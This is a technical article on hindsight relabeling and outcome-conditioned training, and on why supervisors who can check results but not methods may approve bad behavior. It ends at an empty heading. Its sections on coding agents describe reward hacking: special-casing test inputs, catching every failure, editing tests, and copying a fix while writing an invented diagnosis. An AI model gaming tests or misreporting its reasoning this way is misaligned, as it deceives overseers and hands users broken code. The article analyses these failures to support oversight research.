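# Hindsight relabeling and its risks when supervisors know outcomes but not methods

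## What relabeling is and what a supervisor can check

Hindsight relabeling is a technique for training AI systems on attempts that missed their goal. The trainer keeps the record of the attempt, replaces the original goal with one the attempt did achieve, and trains the system on the result as if it were a success. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for what it does. It became widely known in 2017 through Hindsight Experience Replay, a method for robot arms, and developers now apply it to much larger models. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, labels a robot's failed runs with the tasks they accomplished, using a model that handles both images and text.

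In a related practice, the trainer shows a language model the correct answer to a question, asks for reasoning that leads to it, and trains the model on that reasoning. Both practices require someone to know the outcome, but most of the risks arise because no one has to know whether the method was good.

Suppose a company has a small program that counts the days between two dates, and one of its twelve tests fails. The company tells a software agent, a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands, to make the program pass its tests. The agent's supervisor is the person whose verdict decides what the training rewards. She can run the tests in a few seconds and see which ones pass, but she does not know the programming language and could not have written the fix.

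### Policies, goals and trajectories

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent picks its next action. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. For the software agent, the state is the contents of the files and whatever the agent has read so far, and an action is a single edit or command. A *goal-conditioned policy*, π(a | s, g), also takes a goal g as input, so one policy can serve many goals. The software agent follows a policy of this kind, and g is the written instruction. If the instruction changes to translating the program's comments into French, the agent should act differently.

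A *trajectory* is the record of one attempt from start to finish, written τ = (s₀, a₀, r₀, s₁, a₁, r₁, …, s_T), where s is the state, a the action and r the reward at each step. In one trajectory, for example, the agent opens the test file, searches for the function the test calls, changes a line, runs the tests and stops.

Rewards in such tasks are often *sparse*, meaning zero almost everywhere. *GCHR* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard form: r(s, g) = 1 if φ(s) = g, and 0 otherwise. The function φ extracts the features of a state that matter for the goal. Here the state is a disk full of files, and φ keeps only the list of test results. An agent that found the faulty function but mistyped the repair gets the same zero reward as an agent that did nothing.

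Much language model training uses no explicit reward. The developer samples many attempts, discards those that fail a check, and *fine-tunes* the model on the rest, which means training it further on them. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced *STaR*, a method by which a language model learns from its own reasoning. They point out that training only on the attempts that pass approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, because attempts with zero reward contribute nothing to the update.

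### Changing the goal after the attempt

Suppose the agent stops with the twelfth test still failing. But it has rewritten the part of the program that reads dates, and the program now rejects "31 April" with a clear message instead of crashing. A trainer who filters by the tests would discard this run, while one who relabels would keep every step and change the instruction to "make the program reject impossible dates with a clear message."

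Hindsight relabeling turns (g, τ) into (g′, τ), where g′ is a goal that τ achieved. The states and actions stay the same, and the trainer recomputes the rewards for the new goal. This is legitimate because, as *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) explains, the goal an agent was pursuing does not affect how the environment responds to its actions. An edit to the date reader changes the program in the same way whatever instruction prompted it. The relabeled record is therefore accurate about what the edits do, but it is not a sample of how the policy would act if someone asked for g′, since π(a | s, g) and π(a | s, g′) generally differ. Researchers call such data *off-policy*, and the training method must be able to handle it.

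*Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) defines hindsight as the capacity to use information about how far one goal was achieved while the agent intended another. For a robot arm pushing a block, that information is easy to get, because φ can compute the achieved goal from the block's position. Lei and colleagues allow the new goal to be taken from any later point in the trajectory, so one failed push can provide many new goals.

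Software has no such φ. The edited program fulfills "reject impossible dates," "change the date reader," and "leave the twelfth test failing," and someone has to decide which is worth teaching. In *AgentHER*, Ding (2026) has language models decide and sets two conditions for a valid hindsight goal. The observations in the trajectory must support every factual claim the new goal implies, and two independent language-model judges must each be sufficiently confident that the trajectory successfully demonstrates the goal. In Ding's example, an agent searches seven suppliers and settles on one just above the price cap. The trajectory fails the original request but is a complete and correct comparison of suppliers.

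*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* uses similar precautions. The labeling model can mark a run as having accomplished nothing, and a separate query, which can return "unsure," tests whether the run completes the new instruction. These checks mostly test whether the label fits the result. Ding's pipeline also drops runs with contradictory reasoning or invented observations, which is a partial check on how the agent worked.

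### Showing the answer first

*Outcome conditioning* means giving a model the desired or achieved result as input while it produces the behavior leading to that result, or while the trainer scores it on that behavior. Relabeling is one way to get data for this, since the goal in a relabeled example is a result the attempt produced. The other common way is to show the model the right answer before it writes anything.

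In the program example, the trainer might already have a patch (a set of edits) that an experienced programmer wrote for the same fault. She shows the agent the patch, asks for a diagnosis that ends in exactly those edits, and fine-tunes the agent on the diagnosis. She leaves the patch out of the training prompt. Zelikman and colleagues do the same with their hints, so the training example looks as if the model had found the reasoning unaided.

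Relabeling keeps the old behavior and changes the goal to g′, which the agent did not know while it worked. Showing the model the answer, as the hints in *STaR* do, keeps the goal and produces new behavior, which the model generates knowing the answer. The two procedures are easy to confuse because both turn a failure into a training success, and *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the hints in *STaR* as a hindsight relabeling of failed attempts.

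A user who wants the program to reject impossible dates will type that instruction, so g′ is available when the system is in use as well as in training. The finished patch is available only in training, which makes it *privileged information*. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) attributes the problem to the difference between the reasoning a model writes when it can see the answer and the reasoning it has to write when it can't.

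Lee and colleagues express the same contrast in symbols. *Answer-blind reasoning* is reasoning c that a model writes from the question q alone, so it is sampled from P(c | q). *Answer-conditioned reasoning* is reasoning that a model writes after also seeing the correct final answer a(q), so it is sampled from P(c | q, a(q)). A deployed model can sample only from P(c | q).

### Solving the task, checking the result, checking the method

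Supervisors differ in whether they can solve the task themselves, check the result, and check the method. In the program example, checking the result means running the tests, and checking the method means reviewing both the edits and how the agent arrived at them.

A senior programmer who knows the code has all three. A referee may be able to check the method of a mathematical proof line by line without being able to find the proof. The alignment researcher Jan Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, mentions chess, where anyone can see who won without understanding the winner's strategy. Like the chess spectator, the supervisor of the date program can check only the result. Relabeling and related methods are most tempting, and hardest to police, in this case.

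It is also common for a supervisor to be able to judge an outcome without knowing how to produce it. Murphy says that one reason to train language models by reinforcement rather than on human demonstrations is that verification is often easier than generation. People can say which of two answers they prefer more easily than they can write a good one, and code either passes a set of tests or fails. Leike argues that the principle holds across many domains, with some exceptions. For instance, it is easier to write your signature than to tell whether a given scribble is yours.

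But the principle covers two rather different situations. In chess, winning is the whole goal, because the rules already exclude every illegitimate way to win. Twelve passing tests cover only a sample of what the company wants from a program, because the program also has to work on dates that no test has tried. Leike's main example is closer to the second situation. A language model writes a whole code base, its human evaluators are poor at finding subtle bugs, and a second model points to a suspicious line and an input that breaks it. The evaluators then only have to confirm the bug, which is much easier than finding it.

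Help of this kind belongs to *scalable oversight*, the search for methods of supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor could not do unaided. It can give the supervisor back some ability to judge the method, provided that she can trust the assistant, and Leike calls knowing when to do so a core open problem. (A stricter proposal, informed oversight, would have her approve only methods she understands.)

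### How a passing test can mislead

Suppose all twelve tests pass and the supervisor approves the run. There are at least three ways she may have approved something she did not want.

The agent may have been lucky. Programmers call a test *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Suppose the twelfth test fetches a calendar from a slow server, which responds before the program gives up in only one run in ten. The agent renames a variable, runs the tests and sees them pass. This is a *lucky success*, an approved outcome from an action that usually fails.

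Keeping only the attempts that pass makes luck a bigger problem than it may seem. Suppose that five of a hundred attempts repair the fault and always pass, while the other ninety-five change nothing that matters and each have a one-in-ten chance of passing. On average, nine or ten of the useless attempts will pass, so about two thirds of the attempts that are kept will have fixed nothing. The supervisor can easily reduce this problem by running the test ten times on each attempt, since a useless edit would pass every time only once in ten billion. She can't do this when the outcome can't be repeated.

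The patch may also be correct while the explanation is false. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which catalogs misbehavior by coding agents, describes one agent that retrieved the changes from a project's pull request (a proposed set of edits) and another that searched GitHub for the exact title of the issue. Suppose the agent working on the date program finds the accepted fix this way, copies it, and then writes three paragraphs on how it traced the fault to the handling of leap years. The tests pass because the patch is correct, but the three paragraphs are a *rationalization*, meaning reasoning built backward from an answer the agent already had.

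Such reasoning can still be a sound justification, and a reader might learn from it why the patch works. But it doesn't show the search that would find the patch, so a model fine-tuned on it gets no example of that search. Filtering for correctness doesn't help because, as Lee and colleagues observe, reasoning written toward the right answer is correct by construction.

Finally, the agent may have passed the tests in a way the supervisor would have forbidden. If the failing test checks the number of days from 1 February to 1 March 2024, the agent can add a line that returns 29 for exactly those dates without fixing the leap-year fault. *TestJack* (2026), a work on auditing coding benchmarks, lists this as input special-casing and suggests changing the input slightly to see whether the program still works. Other versions are harder to spot. If a test requires a particular error for malformed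 dates, the agent can wrap the whole program in a block that catches every failure and raises that error, so the program also reports unrelated faults as malformed dates. An agent may also edit the tests.

All of these are *unapproved means*, methods that reach an approved outcome but that the supervisor would reject if she saw and understood them. Seeing a method is not always enough to understand it. The supervisor of the date program could open the file, see the new line, and might guess what the unexplained 29 is for. She would be less likely to understand a table of constants in a language she does not read.

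Special-casing is also a form of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the training signal without doing what its designers wanted. But not every method a supervisor would reject is reward hacking. An agent that actually repairs the leap-year fault by pasting in code whose license the company cannot accept has still done the job the tests were meant to measure.

A better check of the result catches some of these problems. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, the evaluators hold back a random 30 percent of each problem's test cases, up to ten, and do not tell the agent that they exist. A line that returns 29 for one pair of dates will fail on another pair. But hidden tests will not expose the license problem or the invented diagnosis.

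### Outcome and process supervision

*Outcome supervision* rewards or filters attempts by their final result alone. In the program example, the trainer runs the tests and keeps whatever passes.

*Process supervision* rewards or filters attempts based on the steps the agent takes. The trainer would judge whether the agent reproduced the failure, found its cause and changed the responsible code, and would give credit for each step.

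*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) identifies false positives, solutions that reach the correct answer by incorrect reasoning, as the main weakness of checking only final answers. Process supervision is meant to address this by judging the reasoning steps, and *FindTheFlaws* (2025) reports hopes that it leads models to reason more faithfully. But the judge is often another trained model, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that such models can be biased, badly calibrated and open to reward hacking, whereas an outcome reward is hard to hack as long as the verifier is trustworthy. Reading the transcript of the agent's work does not fully solve the problem either. If an agent reads the test files and then writes matching constants, *TestJack* treats this only as supporting evidence of intent, never as primary evidence.

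A supervisor who can check only results must therefore use outcome supervision or rely on a process supervisor whose judgments she cannot check. Relabeling makes her position somewhat worse. Ordinary outcome supervision sets the goal in advance and rejects attempts that miss it, which filters out many bad ones, whereas relabeling chooses a goal to fit the attempt. Suppose the agent special-cases three test inputs and gets the fourth wrong. A filter on the full set of tests would discard that run, but relabeling it with the instruction "make these three tests pass" turns it into a flawless demonstration.

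## A robot arm that learns from missed targets

Someone has to judge what a failed coding attempt achieved, but three coordinates are enough to record where a block ended up on a table. Relabeling became popular through tasks like this. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm at OpenAI to move objects to target positions, and the only feedback was whether the object had arrived.

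Andrychowicz and colleagues began with the problem that an untrained arm moves more or less at random and almost never puts a block on its target, so a sparse reward gives it almost nothing to learn from. The usual remedy is *reward shaping*, which means adding rewards for partial progress, such as bringing the block closer. This takes work, and the researchers mention a brick-stacking system whose designers had to balance five fairly complicated terms.

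*Hindsight Experience Replay* proposes learning from the misses. A hockey player who shoots wide to the right of the net has learned how to score in a net further to the right. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* traces the idea to work by Kaelbling in 1993 and calls Hindsight Experience Replay its most common form.

### Goals, rewards and the replay buffer

In this method, every goal g has a predicate f_g(s) that equals 1 if state s meets the goal and 0 if it does not. For the arm, f_g(s) = 1 when the object lies within a fixed distance of the position g. The reward is −1 for each step that leaves the goal unmet and 0 for a step that meets it, so a slow route receives a lower total reward than a quick one.

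Relabeling also needs a map m from each state s to a goal that s satisfies, so that f_{m(s)}(s) = 1. This is the function φ from the previous section, and for the arm it returns the object's position.

The algorithm runs the policy with some goal g until the episode ends in a final state s_T. It stores every transition (the state, the action, the reward and the next state) along with g in a memory called a *replay buffer*. Then it stores every transition a second time with the goal m(s_T) and recomputes the rewards for that goal. Training draws random batches from the buffer, so the system learns from both versions.

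The agent learns a *value function* Q(s, a, g), which estimates the total future reward if the agent takes action a in state s while pursuing goal g and acts well afterwards. Rewards further in the future count slightly less, by a factor γ per step. Because the goal is an input, a single network covers all goals, including ones not used in training. Schaul and colleagues introduced such networks in 2015 as *universal value function approximators*, and Andrychowicz and colleagues build directly on them.

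### Three bits by hand

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested the method on a puzzle before trying it on robots. The state is a row of n bits, and each action flips one of them. The agent has to turn a random starting row into a random target row. With three bits, the puzzle is small enough to work through on paper.

Suppose the agent starts at 000 with the target 111. It flips the first bit, then the second, then the first again, and ends at 010.

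| Step | Before | Action | After | Reward, goal 111 | Reward, goal 010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 000 | flip first bit | 100 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 100 | flip second bit | 110 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 110 | flip first bit | 010 | −1 | 0 |

All three rewards are the same under the original goal, so the agent can't learn from the episode which flip was useful. When the goal is changed to 010, the third step gets a reward of 0, which gives the agent its first evidence that a particular action in a particular state reaches a goal.

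The route was clumsy, since flipping the second bit at the start would have reached 010 at once. Whether the agent copies the detour depends on the learning algorithm. *Q-learning*, the family used here, updates each transition separately toward the target

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′, g),

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Take γ = 0.98 and let the episode end when the agent reaches the goal. Once the values settle, flipping the first bit from 000 is worth −1 + 0.98 × (−1) = −1.98 for the goal 010, because the state 100 is still two flips away. Flipping the second bit is worth 0. After the agent has tried both, it will prefer the short route, even though the relabeled episode took the long one.

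This is also why the method needs an off-policy algorithm such as Q-learning, which does not depend on samples of how the agent behaves when asked for 010. Q-learning needs only the fact that flipping the first bit of 110 gives 010, and it uses its own estimate of the best next action to calculate the value of the steps that follow.

Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, call relabeled data "extremely off-policy." Ordinary replay data come from a slightly older version of the same policy, whereas relabeling changes the goal. Plappert and colleagues note that methods which add up several consecutive recorded rewards need a correction to use such data, and that a very random environment could bias the result.

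With three bits, an agent would soon hit the target by chance. With 40 bits, there are about a trillion states, and an agent trained the ordinary way will almost never receive a reward other than −1. In the experiment, a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard Q-learning system, solved the puzzle for up to 13 bits without relabeling and up to 50 with it.

### Pushing, sliding and lifting

The robot experiments used a simulation of the Fetch arm, which has seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. In the pushing task, the arm had to move a box across a table with its fingers locked. In the sliding task, the target was out of reach, so the arm had to hit a puck with the right force. In the pick-and-place task, the target was in the air. An attempt succeeded if the object ended less than 7 cm from the target, or less than 20 cm for sliding. The 7 cm limit was fairly generous, since an attempt could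 succeed without the 5 cm wide box touching the target point.

The learning algorithm was DDPG, a relative of DQN for continuous movements, in which one network picks the movement and another estimates its value. Without relabeling, it solved none of the three tasks. Adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states helped a little with sliding but not with the other two. With relabeling, DDPG solved all three almost perfectly, and it still did much better than DDPG alone when every episode had the same target.

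In the pick-and-place task, half of the training episodes began from a recorded state in which the gripper already held the box, because Andrychowicz and colleagues could not get the arm to learn the task otherwise. They later found that the arm could learn it without these starts if some of the targets lay on the table, and Plappert and colleagues trained it that way.

The choice of substitute goal turned out to matter. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared four ways of choosing it:

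- the final state of the episode;
- random states from later in the same episode;
- random states from anywhere in the same episode;
- random states from the whole of training so far.

All but the last method of choosing substitute goals solved pushing and pick-and-place almost perfectly. Only the method that used later states from the same episode came close to solving sliding, and it worked best with four or eight substitute goals for each original one. Performance fell with more than eight, because too little of the data in the buffer still had the original goals.

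Finally, they moved the pick-and-place policy to a real Fetch robot without further training. It succeeded in two of five trials. The simulator had always given it the exact position of the box, while the real robot had to estimate it from a camera. After retraining in simulation with random errors of about a centimeter added to its observations, the policy succeeded in five of five. These are very few trials, but they make it unlikely that the policy depended wholly on a quirk of the simulator.

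More surprisingly, DDPG failed on every task, with or without relabeling, when Andrychowicz and colleagues replaced the sparse reward with shaped rewards based on several simple functions of the distance to the target. Some arms learned not to touch the box, presumably because a clumsy push in the wrong direction earned less reward than doing nothing. More careful shaping might have worked, as it had for other researchers. Plappert and colleagues, who released an updated set of tasks, found that agents trained with relabeling could also learn from distance-based rewards but usually did better with sparse ones.

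### What the label leaves out

The goal in these tasks is an object's position. The Farama Foundation's documentation of the pushing task still defines the goal as three coordinates for the block's final position. The label doesn't include the path the block took, the force the arm used or anything the arm broke on the way, so two runs that leave the block in the same place get the same goal.

The effect appears even in the original work, where Andrychowicz and colleagues report that the arm learned "a mixture of pushing and rolling" in the pushing task. The reward did not favor pushing over rolling. Rolling does no harm when the box is empty, but in a warehouse that ships glassware it could break the contents.

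A stranger case appears in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of systems that met an objective as written without achieving the intended outcome. In 2018 Chopra reported on an arm, trained with Hindsight Experience Replay, that was supposed to slide a block to a target position on a table but moved the table instead. If the goal is a point in the room, moving the table until the block reaches that point meets the goal.

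Relabeling did not create this loophole, because moving the table could earn the sparse reward anyway. But it probably makes such a loophole easier to learn. Without relabeling, shoving the table earns a reward only if the block happens to land on the target. With relabeling, the run is also stored in the buffer as a successful way of getting the block to wherever it ended up. The same mechanism that teaches the arm to push the block can therefore make it good at moving the table before it has hit any assigned target.

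Shaped rewards also have loopholes, so shaping isn't necessarily safer than relabeling. DeepMind (2020) describes an example from the brick-stacking work that Andrychowicz and colleagues cite as a case of laborious shaping. The designers rewarded the arm for raising the bottom face of a red brick, expecting it to put the brick on top of a blue one, but it flipped the red brick over instead.

Shaping a reward requires the designer to know more than rewarding success alone. Andrychowicz and colleagues object that shaping cannot be applied where "we do not know what admissible behaviour may look like." A reward for success alone can still be used there, which is the main attraction of the method. The designer only has to define what counts as reaching the target, and the arm has to learn how to reach it. Plappert and colleagues add that a reward for gradual progress can push the policy toward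 a poor strategy. For instance, a robot hand that has to turn an object may do better to get a proper grip first, but a reward for progress favors turning it at once.

The oversight problem has the same source. Because the reward is the same whatever method the arm uses, the arm can find methods the designer never thought of, but it can also be rewarded for methods she would not accept. If she doesn't know what acceptable behavior looks like, she can't add a condition to exclude them.

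How serious this is depends on what the designer does not know. She may be unable to describe a good way of sliding a puck but still recognize a bad one when she sees it. This is normal with robot arms, because the movements are visible, most people could do the task themselves, and anyone who watches a video will notice that the table has moved. But the training does not require anyone to watch. The schedule in *Hindsight Experience Replay* comes to at least 160,000 attempts, and a formula labels all of them. A designer who could not recognize a bad method even after watching it would be in a much worse position, because reviewing a sample of the runs would not help her.

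### Keeping a constraint when the goal changes

A good reply to all this is that relabeling the goal does not require ignoring safety, since a penalty for breaking things can stay in place whatever the goal is.

Cao, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Tasks with Recovery Policy*, address this for an arm that has to move an object past an obstacle, such as a glass bottle. They give the arm a reward r(s, a, g) and a separate cost c(s, a). The cost does not depend on the goal g, so relabeling an attempt with a different goal does not change the cost of a broken bottle. The aim is to maximize reward while keeping the expected total cost below a limit l.

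The system learns from recorded runs and trains two policies. One learns to reach goals from relabeled data, much as before, and the other, the recovery policy, learns to avoid danger. A third network estimates the future cost of each action, and when the estimate exceeds the threshold l, the recovery policy takes over. In a simulated pick-and-place task with an obstacle and recordings of expert runs, the system reached the goal 94.6 percent of the time with an average cost of 0.87. Four other methods reached it between 58 and 92 percent of the time, with average costs between 1.2 and 6.3.

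The safeguard depends heavily on the data. Cao and colleagues found that the recovery policy could not learn safe actions effectively from random movements, which they filtered out. Li and Zitnik (2025), in *Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning*, later trained the same system only on random runs, in a task where the arm could pass through a forbidden box. It reached the goal in 99 percent of episodes but spent 36 percent of its steps inside the box. A relabeling method that does not explicitly account for such regions reached every goal but spent 46 percent of its steps there, so both would have looked excellent by success rate alone.

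Li and Zitnik's own solution is to relabel the constraint too. They take a random run, mark one region it avoided and another it crossed, and store the run twice, as a success at avoiding the first region and as a failure to avoid the second. To use the trained arm, they specify a region and ask for a success at avoiding it. The arm reached the goal 98.9 percent of the time and spent 4.9 percent of its steps in the box. When they made the box 50 percent wider than any in training, the share of steps spent in it rose to 41 percent.

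So the reply is right in principle and works fairly well in practice, but all of these methods need a designer who can say what to avoid. Cao and colleagues supply the unsafe area as part of the state. In *Safety Guaranteed Manipulation Based on Reinforcement Learning Planner and Model Predictive Control* (2023), Bing, Mavrichev and colleagues noticed that their hindsight-trained arm reached its targets while colliding with things, and added a fixed penalty for collisions. They then put a controller in charge of the short-term movements. In a simulated task with two moving obstacles, when no collisions were allowed, the learned planner alone succeeded in about 75 percent of episodes, and the planner and controller together succeeded in all of them. The controller needed the position and size of every obstacle and a model of how the arm moves.

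A more general version of relabeling has the same requirement. *Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (2020) treats choosing a new goal as inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what reward a given behavior would be good for. Relabeling with the final state is the special case in which the reward depends only on that state. The reward could also depend on force or on the path, so that a run that rolled the box would no longer count as a good example of pushing, but someone would have to write that reward first.

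For an arm on a table, this is usually feasible. Once Chopra had seen the table move, a designer could forbid that with a line of code. It is harder when nobody can recognize a dangerous step by looking at it. Li and Zitnik also tried their method on a model of gene activity in the developing mouse heart, where the task was to steer a cell from one state to another. In real cells, some of the states along the way could lead to tumors. In the experiment, they chose the state the system visited most often as the one to avoid, and the system went around it when another route existed. A biologist using the method on real cells would have to know which states could lead to tumors.

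## Policies conditioned on high scores and the problem of luck

Hindsight Experience Replay uses Q-learning to estimate which actions in a relabeled attempt were good. In 2019, two groups of researchers dropped that step. In *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019) observed that every attempt successfully demonstrates how to reach the state it ended in. An agent can therefore learn by imitating its own attempts, without a value function.

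*Goal-conditioned supervised learning* repeats a short loop. The agent attempts a goal. For every pair of moments in the attempt, the trainer labels the earlier action with the later state, which becomes the new goal, and the number of steps between them. She then trains the policy to predict that action from the earlier state, the new goal and the number of steps. This is *behavioral cloning* applied to the agent's own actions instead of the usual expert's.

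In the three-bit puzzle, imitation copies the three-flip detour to 010, whereas Q-learning finds the short route. Ghosh and colleagues accept this because they count an attempt as successful if the agent is at the goal when time runs out, and the detour puts it at 010 after three steps. They prove that if every action always has the same result, and the data include every action, the policy that best imitates the relabeled data is also the best at reaching goals.

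Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, does the same with scores. Ordinary reinforcement learning predicts rewards from actions, while *upside-down reinforcement learning* takes the desired reward as an input, in commands such as "get so much reward within so much time," and outputs an action. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) built a working version in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*. Their program keeps the best attempts so far, trains the agent on them, and then gives it a target score between the average of the top attempts and one standard deviation above that average.

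The best-known method of this kind is the Decision Transformer (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which uses the type of network behind language models. It represents each attempt as a sequence (R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …), where the *return-to-go* R̂ₜ is the sum of the rewards from step t to the end. This number comes from the record during training, but when the trained model is used, the user enters the total she wants and the program subtracts each reward as it arrives. On nine standard data sets of simulated running and hopping, where an expert scores 100, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, compared with 63.9 for Conservative Q-Learning, a strong method that uses a value function.

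These methods are all forms of outcome conditioning. *RvS* (2021) puts them in a single framework where the outcome can be a goal or an average future reward.

### What the policy learns

A perfectly trained policy of this kind takes each action as often as it occurs in the recorded attempts that had the requested outcome. Srivastava and colleagues point out that in a small problem, these frequencies can be found by counting. The frequency of action a in state s is the fraction of stretches that begin with a, among all recorded stretches that start in s and earn the requested score.

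Bayes' rule shows what this fraction depends on. The probability that action a and outcome o occur together in state s is P(a | s, o) × P(o | s), and it is also P(o | s, a) × P(a | s). Setting the two equal gives

P(a | s, o) = P(o | s, a) × P(a | s) / P(o | s).

By Bayes' rule, P(a | s, o) is proportional to P(o | s, a) × P(a | s), because the denominator, P(o | s), is the same for every action. In state s, the first factor is how often the action led to the outcome, and the second is how often the action appears in the data. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener et al., 2022) derives this and describes the policy as a reweighting of the behavior in the data.

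Neither factor is the action's average result. The policy predicts what the agent probably did given a good outcome, which is different from what the agent should do to get one.

### A gamble

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives 10 with probability 0.1 and −5 otherwise, so its average reward is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−5) = −3.5. The data consist of 1,000 attempts, half of them safe and half risky, and the results match the odds exactly.

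| Action | Attempts | Paid 10 | Paid 1 | Paid −5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 1 |
| Risky | 500 | 50 | 0 | 450 | −3.5 |

The user wants a high score and asks for 10. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the risky action is

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1.

The policy gambles every time and averages −3.5, which is worse than the −1.25 average from picking actions at random. More data would not help, and neither would making the gamble rare in the data. Even if only one attempt in a thousand had been risky, every record with a score of 10 would still come from a risky attempt.

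The data include 450 losses that show the risk of gambling, but each is labeled −5, so they affect only what the policy does when asked for −5. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) explain in *You Can't Count on Luck* that gambling always wins among the attempts that won, even though it can lose in the real environment.

The flaky test's lucky success is one example of this problem. The calculation there also used Bayes' rule, and it showed that only about a third of the passing attempts contained a real fix. A supervisor who trains only on the passing attempts is conditioning on "pass."

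The user could ask for 1, and the policy would then play safe, but she would have to know that 1 is the best score the agent can get reliably, which is part of what she wanted the training to find out. Asking for 1 also does not always work. Paster and colleagues have a version with a second gamble that sometimes scores 1 but averages −2.5. When the user asks for 1, the policy takes this gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17, although it could get 1 every time.

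If the only scores are 0 and 1, asking the policy for either one may not produce good behavior. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example in which the better action is rare in the data. Suppose it succeeds 90 percent of the time but makes up only 10 percent of the attempts, while the worse action succeeds 10 percent of the time and makes up the rest. The two actions contribute equally many successes, so a policy asked for success picks each half the time. It succeeds in 50 percent of attempts, compared with 18 percent in the data and 90 percent if it always chose the better action.

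From the start, Schmidhuber reserved the basic method for environments without randomness. For random environments, he proposed using expected rewards as commands, or giving the network the exact time step, so that "a few lucky past experiences" would not mislead it. Srivastava and colleagues note that their way of choosing commands assumes the agent can repeat its past scores with high probability.

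### When asking for a high score works

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a guarantee for policies conditioned on a score. It has three conditions:

- at every step, the result of an action departs from its usual result with probability at most ε;
- the requested score occurs in the data with probability at least α;
- the request falls by each reward as the agent receives it.

If an attempt lasts H steps and each reward lies between 0 and 1, the policy's average score falls short of the requested score by at most ε(1/α + 2)H². Without randomness, ε is 0 and there is no shortfall. The policy is then optimal if the user requests the best achievable score and that score occurs in the data.

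The guarantee puts no useful limit on the shortfall in the gamble. With the payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, ε is 0.1, α is 0.05 and H is 1, so the bound is 0.1 × (20 + 2) = 2.2, but no shortfall can exceed 1. The term 1/α is more worrying for anyone who wants to ask for exceptional results, because the rarer the requested score, the larger the share of attempts that may have reached it by luck.

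This also helps explain why the Decision Transformer did so well in 2021. Paster and colleagues point out that the usual test problems, such as simulated walking and Atari games, have little or no randomness, so an agent can repeat a sequence of actions that worked once and expect it to work again. They name driving and holding a conversation as tasks where this fails.

Even without randomness, a policy conditioned on the score of a whole attempt generally cannot combine the good beginning of one attempt with the good ending of another, as a value function can. Researchers call combining attempts this way *stitching*. Chen and colleagues found shortest paths through a small network of points by training only on random walks, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that this does not work for all problems. In one of their examples, the number of attempts needed grows roughly as 10 to the power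 H/2, where H is the number of steps, so 20 steps require about ten billion attempts. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still lists difficulty with stitching as the central limitation of Decision Transformers.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a remedy in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* At every step, their method uses the highest return-to-go that the data contain for the current state, rather than fixing a total at the start and subtracting rewards from it. In their illustration, three recorded attempts scored 80, 81 and 75. A standard policy could at best copy the attempt that scored 81, but the new method scores higher by switching from one attempt to another midway. They prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as any that follows the subtraction rule, and that a version that looks several steps ahead can find the best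 policy the data support.

This improves stitching but does not solve the problem of luck. In the version that Liu and colleagues analyze for environments without randomness, the requested return is the highest one recorded. In the gamble, that would be 10, so the policy would pick the risky action again.

### Conditioning on what the agent controls

According to Paster and colleagues, the agent can reliably achieve a requested outcome if and only if the environment's responses to each action have the same probabilities in the attempts with that outcome as in the data as a whole. The request for 10 fails this test because the risky action wins a tenth of the time in the full data but every time in the records labeled 10, a difference that measures luck.

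ESPER corrects for luck by replacing each attempt's own score with the average score of similar attempts. One network sorts the attempts into groups, and another tries to predict the environment's next state. Training penalizes the first network when its grouping helps the second one predict, so the groups reflect what the agent did rather than how lucky it was. In the gamble, the natural groups are the safe attempts, which average 1, and the risky attempts, which average −3.5. The highest label is now 1, so a user who asks for it gets the safe action.

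In three tests where the best possible score was 1, ESPER, which conditions on averages, did much better than a method that conditions on raw scores. ESPER scored 1.0 versus −0.02 on a gambling problem, 0.99 versus 0.80 at Connect Four with an unpredictable opponent, and 0.81 versus 0.57 on the number puzzle 2048. Conservative Q-Learning also solved the gambling problem but scored lower than ESPER on the two games.

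In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) object that two very different behaviors can have the same average score, so a policy conditioned on that average will mix them. They instead condition the policy on a learned summary of the attempt, which must carry no information about future rewards or states beyond what the history and the agent's action already reveal. A separate value function then picks the summary with the best expected score.

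A supervisor who cannot judge the agent's methods can still use both repairs, as long as she has enough attempts and some way to tell which of them are alike. But the repairs deal only with luck. A software agent that special-cases the tests passes them every time, so its average score is as high as that of an agent that fixed the program.

### Repeated training

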